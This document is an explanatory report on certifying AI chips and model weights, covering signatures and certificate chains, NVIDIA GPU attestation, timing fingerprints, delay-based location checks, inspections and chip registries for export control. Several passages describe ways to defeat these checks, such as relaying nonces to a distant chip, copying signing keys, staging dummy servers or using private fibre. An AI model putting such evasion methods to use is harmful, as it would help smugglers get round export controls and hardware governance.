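# Authorities that certify AI chips and model weights

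## What does it mean to vouch for an AI chip or a model?

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic that trains and runs large AI models. A trained model is a set of files, chiefly its weights, which are the numbers set during training. Both chips and weights cross borders with little proof of origin. The serial number on a chip's case is easy to copy, and a file name is even easier. A certifying authority tries to supply that proof by signing a statement about a chip or a file. Anyone who trusts the authority can check the signature without having to trust whoever holds the chip or offers the file.

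Export control is the most prominent reason for wanting an authority to certify AI chips. The United States requires licences for sending its most advanced AI chips to China, and exporters can lie on the paperwork. In one case, prosecutors allege that a Californian dealer gave US manufacturers false documents about the destination of servers worth more than $300 million (NDTV Profit, *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*). People who download model weights worry instead that somebody altered the file in transit.

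AI companies also make promises about their own conduct. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) wrote that outsiders are often badly placed to tell whether a developer does what its principles promise. One of their ten recommendations was for security features in AI chips. They also acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified.

### Digests, signatures and certificates

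A hash function, a tool older than the AI industry, turns a file of almost any size into a short string called a digest. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies several hash functions, including SHA-256. SHA-256 gives a digest of 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters, for any input shorter than 2^64 bits, a limit far above the size of any model's weights. Changing a single weight will almost certainly change the digest, and finding two different files with the same digest would take an impractical amount of computing. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same file by comparing digests. Different digests don't prove that they have different models, though, because the same weights saved in another format give an unrelated digest.

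A digest does not show who computed it, so people use digital signatures to identify who signed the data. The signatory keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signatory typically hashes the data and uses the private key to compute a signature from the digest. The recipient hashes the data again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches the digest. A valid signature shows that the data are unchanged and that someone with the private key signed them. It does not show that the signer was the key's rightful owner, because a thief with a copy of the key can make equally valid signatures. Security therefore depends on keeping private keys secret.

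Anyone can publish a public key under any name. The usual remedy is a certificate, a short document signed by a certificate authority that binds a public key to a named person, organisation or device until an expiry date. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets out the rules for the internet's common certificate format. It states that the authority may have tested that the applicant controls the private key, or may have taken the applicant's word; the signature is equally valid in both cases.

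Nobody can store the public key of every authority, so certificates come in chains. Authority A signs a certificate for B's key, and B signs one for C's, so a checker who already trusts A's key can verify B's and then C's. A's key is the trust anchor, which the checker trusts without another authority vouching for it. A root authority signs its own certificate, and the checker accepts it because somebody installed it in advance.

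The technology does not require one root for the whole world, and engineers have changed their minds about which authority should be the anchor. A 1993 scheme for secure email put one root, under the auspices of the Internet Society, at the top of every chain. Cooper and colleagues dropped that requirement. In their design, a chain may start at the top of a hierarchy or with an authority in the user's own domain, which in some settings is the one the user trusts most. Two authorities can also certify each other.

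An authority may also have to revoke a certificate before it expires, for example because a private key has leaked. The classic method is a signed list of revoked serial numbers, which the authority reissues every hour, day or week. A checker with last week's list will still accept a certificate that the authority revoked yesterday. An online query removes most of this delay, but the checker then has to trust the service that answers it, whereas a signed list can safely come from an untrusted server.

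### One chip, from root key to verdict

Suppose a hospital wants to use a rented chip to run a model on patient records. It will send the records only if the chip is genuine and the maker has approved its firmware, the chip's built-in control software. The steps in this example are the usual ones.

1. The chipmaker creates a root key pair, locks the private half away and publishes the public half. A checking service that the hospital trusts stores the public half as its trust anchor.
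2. With the root key, the maker signs a certificate for its factory's key. The factory signs a certificate for a key inside chip 4471. The private half of that key never leaves the chip.
3. Two years later the hospital asks about chip 4471. The checking service sends the chip a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. A protected part of the chip hashes the firmware, puts the digest beside the nonce, signs both with the chip's key and returns them with the two certificates.
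5. The service uses the root key to check the factory's certificate, the factory's key to check the chip's certificate, and the chip's key to check the report. Both certificates are in date and absent from the revocation lists. The nonce is the one it sent, so the report is not an old recording.
6. The service compares the firmware digest with the reference values, which are the digests the maker has published for approved firmware. It finds a match and signs a verdict: genuine chip, approved firmware.
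7. The hospital reads the verdict and decides whether to send the records.

Step 2 matters more than it seems to, because if the factory lets chip 4471's key leak, an ordinary computer can sign reports as chip 4471 and the service will accept them. The verdict also applies only to the moment the chip signs, since the firmware could change a second later. The exchange doesn't reveal which country the chip is in, who is renting it, or what it computed last week.

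### Who does what

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, supplies the common vocabulary for such exchanges. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it for information and not as a standard.

In their terms, the chip is the attester. The maker is the endorser, because it vouches that the chip can measure itself and sign reliably, and it is also the provider of the reference values. The checking service is the verifier, and the hospital is the relying party. Two other parties, who are easy to overlook, set the policies of the verifier and the relying party. Attestation shows a system to be in a good state only "for some value of 'good'", in the document's words, and these two parties decide what counts as good.

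The evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the chip sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a verdict, and shows that verdict to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party collects the evidence from the chip and forwards it to the verifier, which can expose details of the chip's internals to every relying party that asks for evidence.

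Birkholz and colleagues allow one organisation to hold any combination of these roles, and the chip industry combines them in practice. NVIDIA makes the chips and also runs services that evaluate the chips' evidence, supply reference values and report whether certificates are still valid. A customer who relies on all of these gets some protection against a dishonest cloud operator but none against a dishonest NVIDIA. The customer could run the verifier itself, even on its own machine, but it would ordinarily still rely on NVIDIA's endorsement.

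### Identifying, judging, permitting

An authority over chips or models can have three different powers. It can identify a chip or model, judge its state, and permit or refuse its use. People use "certified" for all three, which is misleading because success at one is no evidence about the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines hardware attestation as signed evidence about a component's identity, configuration and operating state; the definition does not include permission to use the component.

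An authentic product can still cause serious harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers across the world. The update really did come from CrowdStrike. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, put the losses at $5.4 to $10 billion. Similarly, a valid signature on model weights shows who released the file, but the model may still have a dangerous flaw that the developer missed.

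A true identity does not make the use lawful either. US prosecutors have charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert at least $510 million worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). The FBI alleges that they set up fake equipment to pass audits. One of the men, a Super Micro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty, NDTV Profit reports. If the charges are true, the servers in China contained real Nvidia chips that could have passed every check in the hospital example.

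An auditor who demanded a signed report from each machine would, however, have had a good chance of catching the alleged dummies, because a dummy has no factory key. Someone could still fool the auditor by relaying the auditor's nonce to a real server abroad and passing back the reply. Birkholz and colleagues warn about this general kind of trick, in which a verifier accepts claims that come from another, more trustworthy environment.

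They also give a simpler example of why identity and good health do not amount to permission. A company wants the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of a certain make. The maker's endorsement helps authenticate a laptop, but the company still needs a list of its own machines, and somebody has to decide what goes on it.

Often a relying party controls permission by withholding something. For example, a developer might release the key to an encrypted model only to a device that passes attestation. The chip itself can also enforce permission. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers both chips that sign certificates about how they produced a model and chips that block forbidden work. Certificates don't help with a hidden cluster, because its owner can choose never to show any. Chips that block forbidden work would cover that case if they were also tamper-proof,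 but according to the paper, this approach is likely to involve major technical difficulties and serious tradeoffs.

Certificates about training are still mostly a plan. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a simple early target for research, which is to check how many arithmetic operations went into training a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says verification mechanisms on AI chips still need research and development before a regulator or treaty body could depend on them.

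The power to identify chips and the power to refuse them overlap at one point, revocation. If every cloud customer and software supplier insists on a valid chip certificate, an authority that revokes a chip's certificate has more or less switched that chip off, even if its founders meant it only to identify chips. Its power to refuse depends on how many others insist on its certificates.

### Candidates for the job

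Five kinds of body could plausibly act as the authority. The table lists the powers each could hold, whether or not it holds them now.

| Candidate | Identify | Judge state | Permit or refuse use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Yes: it installs the keys at the factory | Yes: it publishes reference values and can run the verifier | Possible, through firmware that needs its signature |
| Government | Possible, with the maker's help or its own register of chips | Possible, through inspectors or a verifier of its own | Yes in law, through export licences; in hardware only with chips built for it |
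| Cloud provider | Yes, for its own machines and customers | Possible, for machines it runs | Yes: it can close an account |
| Standards foundation | Possible, as a root for developers who sign their models | Possible, by setting the tests that others apply | Weak: it can withdraw a certificate that others require |
| International body | Possible, through a register of declared chips | Possible, by checking certificates about workloads | Only if states agree to chips that obey it |

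A chip's maker has a large head start over other bodies that might vouch for it, because it can build the means of verification into the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, for example, that the root of trust in Nvidia's H100 is a set of keys that the maker fuses into the chip during manufacture. A government or an international body could avoid relying on the maker's blanket endorsement by using the kind of verifier that Birkholz and colleagues describe. Such a verifier stores the keys of individual devices, after a security analysis of each device or a check with its endorser, and trusts only those devices instead of everything the maker vouches for. It would still have to trust that the factory kept no copy of the private keys.

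## How does an AI chip prove its identity, and who judges the proof?

NVIDIA already sells most of what the hospital needed. Its recent data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip it makes) leave the factory with a secret key inside, and the company runs online services that check what those GPUs sign. The check is part of confidential computing, a set of protections that keep a customer's data secret even from the cloud company that owns the machine.

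### From the factory key to the signed result

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of this feature, describes how each GPU gets its keys. NVIDIA fuses a device identity key into the GPU and certifies that key. Whenever the GPU starts up, permanent boot code checks the firmware before running it. The GPU then combines its fused secret with measurements of that firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the device identity key. A GPU that starts with different firmware therefore gets a different attestation key.

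A verifier first collects five certificates. The GPU supplies two, for its attestation key and its device identity key. The driver, the software that lets the rest of the computer use the GPU, supplies the other three, the last of which is NVIDIA's root certificate. A hacked driver could supply a false root, so the verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with a copy it already holds. It then checks the signatures along the chain and queries an online NVIDIA service to find out whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

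That revocation check is important because a GPU's certificates can have no practical expiry date. In the sample results that Intel (2026) publishes for developers, the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, so NVIDIA can withdraw that GPU's identity only by revoking its certificate.

Next the verifier sends a nonce and asks for the report. The GPU returns 64 measurement records, each with a digest of some component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. According to NVIDIA, the measurements also cover how the hardware initialised and some settings that change while the GPU is running. The report also includes the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. The GPU signs the report with the attestation key.

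NVIDIA generates the reference values when it builds each version of the driver or the VBIOS, then signs them and hosts them online. The verifier downloads the two files that match the versions in the report and checks their signatures against another NVIDIA root certificate that it holds locally. Then it compares the GPU's measurements with the permitted values in those files. Outsiders can download the files too, and a wiki page of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) shows how to do so with a short command and no login. The catalogue on that page also lists files for network cards and switches.

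If everything matches, the verifier reports a pass. When the verifier is NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, it issues the pass as a signed token, as in the passport model. NVIDIA runs this service in an attested enclave, an isolated environment that should make it hard for an intruder to tamper with verdicts, although NVIDIA still controls the service. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the user then sees the result and chooses whether to put the GPU into its ready state.

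### Who can run the verifier?

NVIDIA offers remote, hybrid and customer-managed attestation. In the remote arrangement, software on the customer's machine collects the evidence and NVIDIA's cloud does everything else. NVIDIA calls this arrangement the most secure in the title of its instructions, *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*.

Whether that label is right depends on whom the customer is worried about. If an intruder may have taken over the customer's own machines, it makes sense to keep the verifier and the reference values elsewhere. Keeping them remote is the worst choice if the customer is worried about NVIDIA, or about a government that can give NVIDIA orders.

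The hybrid arrangement described in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* moves the comparison to the customer's machine. The local verifier still fetches reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA, so it can't complete verification on a network with no outside connection. For such networks, a product called Trust Outpost stores copies of both on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says that access requires an agreement with the company. Stored copies also bring back the problem of outdated revocation lists, which can miss recent revocations.

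Verifiers offered by other organizations can still depend on NVIDIA to judge its GPUs. Intel Trust Authority, a cloud service that verifies Intel's own processors, also accepts evidence from NVIDIA GPUs. By default, Intel forwards that evidence to NVIDIA, checks the certificate on NVIDIA's signed answer and copies the answer into its own token. If NVIDIA's service is down in this setup, Intel issues no token. Intel also offers a local verifier for GPU evidence, which doesn't request a live verdict from NVIDIA but still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation answers. NVIDIA has customers set up Trustee, a verifier they can run themselves, to send GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service.

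| Arrangement | Who judges the GPU's report | What still comes from NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | NVIDIA | The whole verdict |
| Hybrid | The customer | Live reference values and revocation answers |
| Trust Outpost | The customer | The same data, stored on the premises, and permission to use the product |
| Intel Trust Authority, by default | NVIDIA, while Intel judges the processor | The whole verdict on the GPU |
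| Intel Trust Authority with a local verifier | Intel | Reference values and revocation answers |

All five arrangements also start from a key that NVIDIA installed and a root certificate that NVIDIA issued. Running the verifier protects a customer from outages of NVIDIA's remote service and from a false result from that service on a particular GPU, but not from bad firmware that NVIDIA has approved. If NVIDIA signed reference values for firmware with a back door, a GPU running that firmware would pass under every arrangement in the table.

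An outsider trying to work out independent reference values can hash a firmware file, but somebody still has to judge what the firmware does. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, describe the firmware on current GPUs as closed-source. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports a similar lack of public information about an H100's control registers. In a scan from the host computer, confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public documentation explains what all the registers do.

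The services also give NVIDIA information about its customers. The privacy notices for its remote verifier and its reference value service have the same wording. NVIDIA collects IP addresses and information about the GPU, including its unique identity and the certificates that identify it. It uses the data to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting. It promises to delete the data when it no longer needs them for those purposes, but the notices set no time limit.

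Moving the comparison in-house doesn't stop this flow. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, a revocation query contains an identifier for the certificate. A hybrid verifier that asks about a particular GPU's certificate therefore lets NVIDIA see which GPU somebody is checking, and when. If the request goes through Intel's cloud, NVIDIA presumably sees Intel's IP address, but the evidence still identifies the GPU.

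### Why the main processor has to attest too

The hospital's records would reach the GPU through a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others). If the cloud operator can read the virtual machine's memory, it can copy the records before they reach the GPU, and the GPU would still pass its check. Intel therefore advises against relying on GPU attestation alone.

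The missing protection comes from a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor, which isolates the whole virtual machine from the operator. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for running AI workloads confidentially, builds on both and adds NVIDIA's GPU attestation. With TDX, the processor signs a measurement of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch, and the customer checks this signed measurement together with the GPU's report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes this process for Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on a shared secret and use it to encrypt the data passing between them.

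The customer now trusts two chipmakers instead of one, and a serious flaw in either company's product can expose the data. Monfared and colleagues list several practical attacks on processors' trusted execution environments and note that NVIDIA's protection does not cover advanced physical attacks.

Even when both checks pass, the encryption has gaps. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* examined the memory, readable by the operator, that the virtual machine and the GPU use to exchange commands. The commands were encrypted, but most of the accompanying bookkeeping data was in plain text. An operator could use that data to follow the commands being issued, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them.

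Large models usually need several GPUs, and the links between GPUs are harder to attest. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a Blackwell server with eight B300 GPUs connected through two switches. On the previous generation, a customer who wanted several GPUs in confidential mode had to take the whole connected group. On the B300 server, the operator can divide the eight GPUs among customers in sets of one, two, four or eight. In the test, two customers with two GPUs each ran side by side, and each could see only its own pair.

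A customer on this server can verify the processor, the GPUs and their confidential mode, and can see whether the links look healthy. The customer can't verify the operator's Fabric Manager, the program that sets up the switches, or the routing tables that determine where traffic between GPUs can go. Encryption on the links should limit what a misrouted message reveals, but the customer still has to trust the operator to route traffic correctly. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which sells confidential computing, and they had the server only for a limited time. Both facts matter more for their speed measurements, which were mostly single runs, than for the finding about routing, which follows from what the attestation evidence contains. They left the networks between servers for later work, so an authority that wanted to know which chips in a data centre were working together would learn little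 from current attestation.

Confidential mode also slows some work down. Yin and Wang found that the B300 server produced text 13 to 27 per cent more slowly on demanding workloads, though changing one software setting recovered more than half of the lost speed in one test. An operator whose customers don't ask for secrecy therefore has a reason to leave the mode off.

### What a pass establishes

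NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines every field in the result, which makes it possible to be exact. A pass means that:

- a key that NVIDIA certified as belonging to one of its GPUs signed the report, and did so in response to this nonce;
- the certificates were valid, and NVIDIA had not revoked them;
- the GPU's measurements matched the values NVIDIA had signed for its driver and VBIOS versions.

The result also shows the GPU's hardware model, its unique identifier, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is off. Some of the definitions are out of date. For example, the definition of the architecture check lists only the Ampere and Hopper generations, but Intel's sample result shows two Blackwell GPUs passing the check.

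There is no field for the owner. The unique identifier is a number, and connecting it to a company takes a sales record or an up-to-date register. If the first buyer sells the GPU, the number stays the same and the record is out of date.

There is no field for location either. NVIDIA sees an IP address when a machine contacts its services, but the address may belong to an intermediary and isn't included in the signed result. A smuggled GPU would therefore keep passing as long as the verifier could get NVIDIA's data and NVIDIA had not revoked the GPU's certificate. NVIDIA could do so if it learned of the theft or diversion. It can also put a certificate on hold, which adds a warning to the result.

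Attestation doesn't identify the chip's user either. A cloud company can attest a GPU and then rent it to somebody no authority has vetted.

The GPU's measurements don't cover the workload, meaning the model and the customer's program, but the processor's measurement covers the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. A relying party that knows the right digest can therefore recognise, say, a particular program for answering medical questions. But if the virtual machine starts as a general-purpose system, its user can install anything afterwards. Monfared and colleagues also point out that the H100 has no sealed log of its use, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge its counters.

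### Identifying GPUs by timing

All of this requires a GPU that supports attestation and a customer who can use it, but many rented GPUs don't give customers that access. The key is also a single point of failure if someone extracts it. In 2026, several researchers tried using small physical differences between chips instead of the key.

The easier task is to tell one product from another. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented five GPUs, each a different product, and timed how long different parts of each chip took to read from memory. The pattern reflects the chip's layout. A B200, for example, consists of two pieces of silicon, and reading across the join took about 30 clock cycles longer. A customer who pays for a B200 and gets an older chip could notice that this delay is missing. The paper also reports 100 per cent accuracy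 at telling two Blackwell GPUs apart, but these were an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000, which differ in their number of cores. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that this doesn't show the method can separate two chips of the same model.

Monfared and colleagues use rounding errors to identify a GPU's model. Different GPU models do the same arithmetic in slightly different ways, which leads to tiny differences in the answers, but all chips of one model make the same errors. The researchers also set puzzles for a T4, an older NVIDIA GPU, while it was running language models. Larger language models slowed the puzzle-solving more, so the timing gave some indication of how busy the GPU was, but not of what it was doing. The researchers present their measurements as rough indicators of use, not as proof.

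Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, compared two GPUs of the same model. They timed how long each of a chip's 142 groups of cores took to read from its shared cache (a small, fast memory). The average times on the two L40s were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 cycles, but the patterns across the groups differed enough that a classifier told the chips apart every time. The patterns also stayed the same after an hour at full load. However, the study compared only two chips, and they ran different driver versions, so the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled.

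The best test so far is in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026). Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from one cloud marketplace and ran a program that makes each GPU's groups of cores race to increase a shared counter. The program records the order in which they reach it, which varies from chip to chip. Anyone could record a fixed fingerprint and replay it, so the program also takes a seed, a number that changes the delays in the race and therefore the correct fingerprint. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They registered eight runs from each set of ten and tried to identify the GPU from the other two.

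In a test of 24 GPUs, a single run identified the right one 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs removed all the errors, though the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy goes down to 98.5 per cent. At that lower bound, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would produce 1,500 mistakes in every round of checks. The real number could be higher because each GPU would have far more GPUs it could be mistaken for.

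The test also didn't include any unregistered GPUs, the case an inspector would care about most. The method picked the closest record, so it would have matched an unregistered GPU to one of the 24 in the register. Catching a substitute requires a rule for when the closest match is still too far away, and the paper gives no error rate for such a rule. Tee and Happel also say they don't know whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes, or whether an attacker could simulate a GPU fast enough to answer in its place.

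The method doesn't need NVIDIA's key, but it still needs an authority to fingerprint each GPU before it is sold, using enough seeds that no check reuses one. One check a week for five years takes 260 seeds. At eight runs of 2.9 seconds per seed, registration would take about 100 minutes per GPU. Whoever keeps the register must keep it secret, because a thief with a copy could look up the answer to every challenge without having the GPU.

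## How can an authority check where a chip is?

NVIDIA's signed result has no field for the chip's location, which export officials most need to know. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, through 2025, smugglers moved chips to China with the combined computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

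GPS signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Most proposals instead involve timing how long a chip takes to answer a message. Brass and Aarne made the case for doing this with AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They found the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fool.

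### Turning delay into distance

The method needs a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends it back, and the server stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the message can't travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

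Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds and signing took almost no time, the chip is within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km of the server. The distance is divided by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. If signing took 2 milliseconds, the limit falls to 800 km.

A smuggler could exploit both assumed numbers. The server can't observe the processing time, so if it subtracts 2 milliseconds but the chip signs in 1, the chip could be 100 km beyond the calculated limit. A careful authority therefore subtracts only the shortest time in which any chip could sign, or subtracts nothing.

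The signal speed is a problem because a smuggler could use radio or laser links instead of fibre. Through air or space, these carry signals at almost 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, so only a distance limit based on that speed holds whatever equipment the smuggler has. At that speed, a 10-millisecond round trip allows a distance of 1,500 km. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,000 km from the nearest part of mainland China, an answer in 10 milliseconds rules out the mainland at either speed. An answer in 15 milliseconds rules it out at fibre speed (1,500 km) but not at vacuum speed (2,250 km).

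The signature is also essential, because an ordinary ping, the standard message for testing a connection, doesn't protect the timing from interference. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) describes attacks that lengthen or shorten the measured delay. An attacker who combines them can fake a chosen location to within a few tens of kilometres. If the reply must include a signature on a fresh nonce, nobody can answer early or without the key.

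### Why a slow answer proves little

The holder of a chip can delay its answer, but can't make the signal travel faster than light. The response time therefore sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server, but no minimum, and a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer 40 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip could be up to 6,000 km away, or across the street on a congested line.

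So an authority can't use delay to prove that a chip is in China. It can only ask the owner to show that the chip is in Malaysia, and investigate if the owner keeps failing. An unsigned technical outline that builds on the IAPS study, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests that each server take about 20 measurements and use the shortest, since congestion only adds time. It also recommends comparing results over hours or days before flagging a chip, to avoid accusing an honest owner with a bad connection.

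A chip that is switched off can't respond. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, acknowledge that the method would miss any diversion during shipping or storage. This gap is serious because smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer. An authority could set a deadline for each chip's first response, but if a chip missed it, the authority would learn only that something had gone wrong, perhaps weeks after the chip had crossed a border.

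### How precise is it, and how many servers does it need?

Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100, using servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial hosting service. Avellar and Grunewald describe the H100 prototype as rudimentary. Neither account gives a measurement of how precisely the chip could be located, so the demonstration is evidence that an H100 can take part in the exchange, but not that a network could be used to determine which side of a border the chip is on.

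The closest published measurements come from Alpay and Alpay, who also tried to locate some of the GPUs they rented. With 30 public measuring stations, they could only narrow the location of a machine supposedly in Sofia to a circle with a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. With 168 stations, they placed a B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest station received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the chip could be at most 79 km from that station. A similar number of stations placed a V100, an older chip, only within 270 km, because its nearest useful station was farther away.

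These results are weaker evidence about export control than they look. The timed replies came from the host computer's network port and no GPU signed them, so the test located the host computer rather than a chip. Alpay and Alpay also assumed that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre. If signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the 79 km limit would become almost 120 km.

General studies of internet location have reached similar precision. The unsigned outline cites accuracy within 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and a similar result in the United States with 450. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng et al., 2024), the source of the American result, reports locating machines within 100 km across a large part of the area it covered.

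The outline proposes using the calibration method of Sheng and colleagues, in which landmarks time messages to one another to estimate how far signals usually get in a given time. The resulting curve gives a maximum distance for each delay, although about 5 per cent of the measured pairs lie beyond it. The curve is tighter than the vacuum limit because ordinary internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. A smuggler with a private fibre line could avoid both and make a distant chip look close. An authority therefore has to choose between the vacuum limit, which is loose but impossible to beat, and the tighter curve, which a well-funded opponent might beat.

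*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats Brass and Aarne's estimate of "several dozen" servers, while a later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is 100 to 500. The total probably matters less than where the servers are. For a chip in Kuala Lumpur, one server in the same city is more useful than fifty in Europe. Places near a restricted border need the closest servers. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so even if signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, a server on Taiwan's west coast would need an answer in less than 0.9 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is across the strait.

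An authority that relies on a single nearby server has to trust whoever controls it, who could report any delay they like. Sheng and colleagues designed their system to tolerate some dishonest servers. When dishonest servers overstated distances, its accuracy stayed above 95 per cent as long as most servers were honest.

### The key has to stay in the chip

The delay limits the distance to whatever holds the signing key, which may not be the chip. A smuggler might send a chip to Shenzhen and leave a computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer the challenges. If the key is still inside the chip, the computer has to forward each nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, and the extra delay reveals that the key is elsewhere. If the smuggler has copied the key, the computer can sign in Kuala Lumpur and the chip passes every check. Tee and Happel developed their fingerprints because of this risk.

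Most GPUs can't run the exchange themselves, so the server's main processor has to do it for them. According to the unsigned outline, the processor should only relay messages that the GPU has signed, and must not be able to copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely.

### Inspections, declarations and signals

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would accept three kinds of evidence: inspections, sworn declarations by companies, and signals from the chips. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that signals were the cheapest of the three, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The article relays reporting by MIT Technology Review and doesn't give the study's assumptions or figures. The ranking is surprising because a sworn statement alone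 should cost less than the network of servers that signals require. It presumably depends on what the study counted, such as the work of checking whether the statements are true.

IAPS's 2024 study put the cost of setting up a signal-based system and running it for several years at less than $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald estimate up to $1 million for the firmware and another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. That yearly range matches 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each, the price Transformer reports. At that price, forty servers would cost $1 million in one year, more than IAPS estimated for the whole system over several years, so the two estimates are compatible only if servers can be much cheaper. Renting ordinary cloud capacity, as in the H100 demonstration, might achieve that. Even $12.5 million a year is less than 3 per cent of the $450 million that the Trump administration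 has requested for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces US export controls, for the 2027 fiscal year.

Avellar and Grunewald also rate the effectiveness of several methods:

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Their rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay check | A running device with this key is near a server | Misses chips that are off; a copied key defeats it | High |
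| On-site inspection | The chips were in the building that day | Expensive; staff can stage it | High |
| Random return request | A particular chip was within a day or two of an embassy | Needs an accurate list of owners | High |
| Remote video inspection | Equipment appears to be in place | Staged or AI-generated video | Medium |
| Export documents | What buyers and sellers declared | Forgery and shell companies | Low |

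The high rating for delay checks deserves some caution. Grunewald works for IAPS, which has promoted the method since 2024, and nobody has published a field trial on chips whose owners were trying to cheat. But AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an insecure check could give officials an early sign of where to look.

Inspections can fail in more basic ways. The dummies in the Super Micro case allegedly carried manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, and prosecutors say one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check everyone's credentials in advance, make sure the equipment runs and, for stronger confirmation, have a chip sign a challenge.

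An authority could also use return requests, picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. A small sample can be enough to detect missing chips. If a tenth of a large buyer's chips are missing, a random sample of 30 will include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, since data centres already replace faulty chips. In one fleet of 1,056 GPUs, the replacement rate was about 0.45 per cent a year.

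Sworn declarations make it riskier to lie about where a chip is, but they don't reveal its location. They work best on companies with assets and a reputation to lose. Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers often use shell companies, which can disappear once the chips have gone.

### Chip registries

Most of these methods depend on somebody knowing where each chip should be. A chip registry is a central list of chips with their identities, owners and approved sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a registry that tracks each chip from fabrication to destruction, and compares it to the way inspectors account for nuclear material. The registry would link each key to its owner, which attestation does not do. If it lists chip 4471 in Kuala Lumpur, the authority knows which landmarks should receive the chip's replies and whom to call if they don't.

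BIS's licence applications and export filings record cumulative shipments, not what each site holds today. The exception is a programme that gives approved foreign data centres standing permission to import chips but requires them to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. To fill the gap, the think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that BIS require notification of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip.

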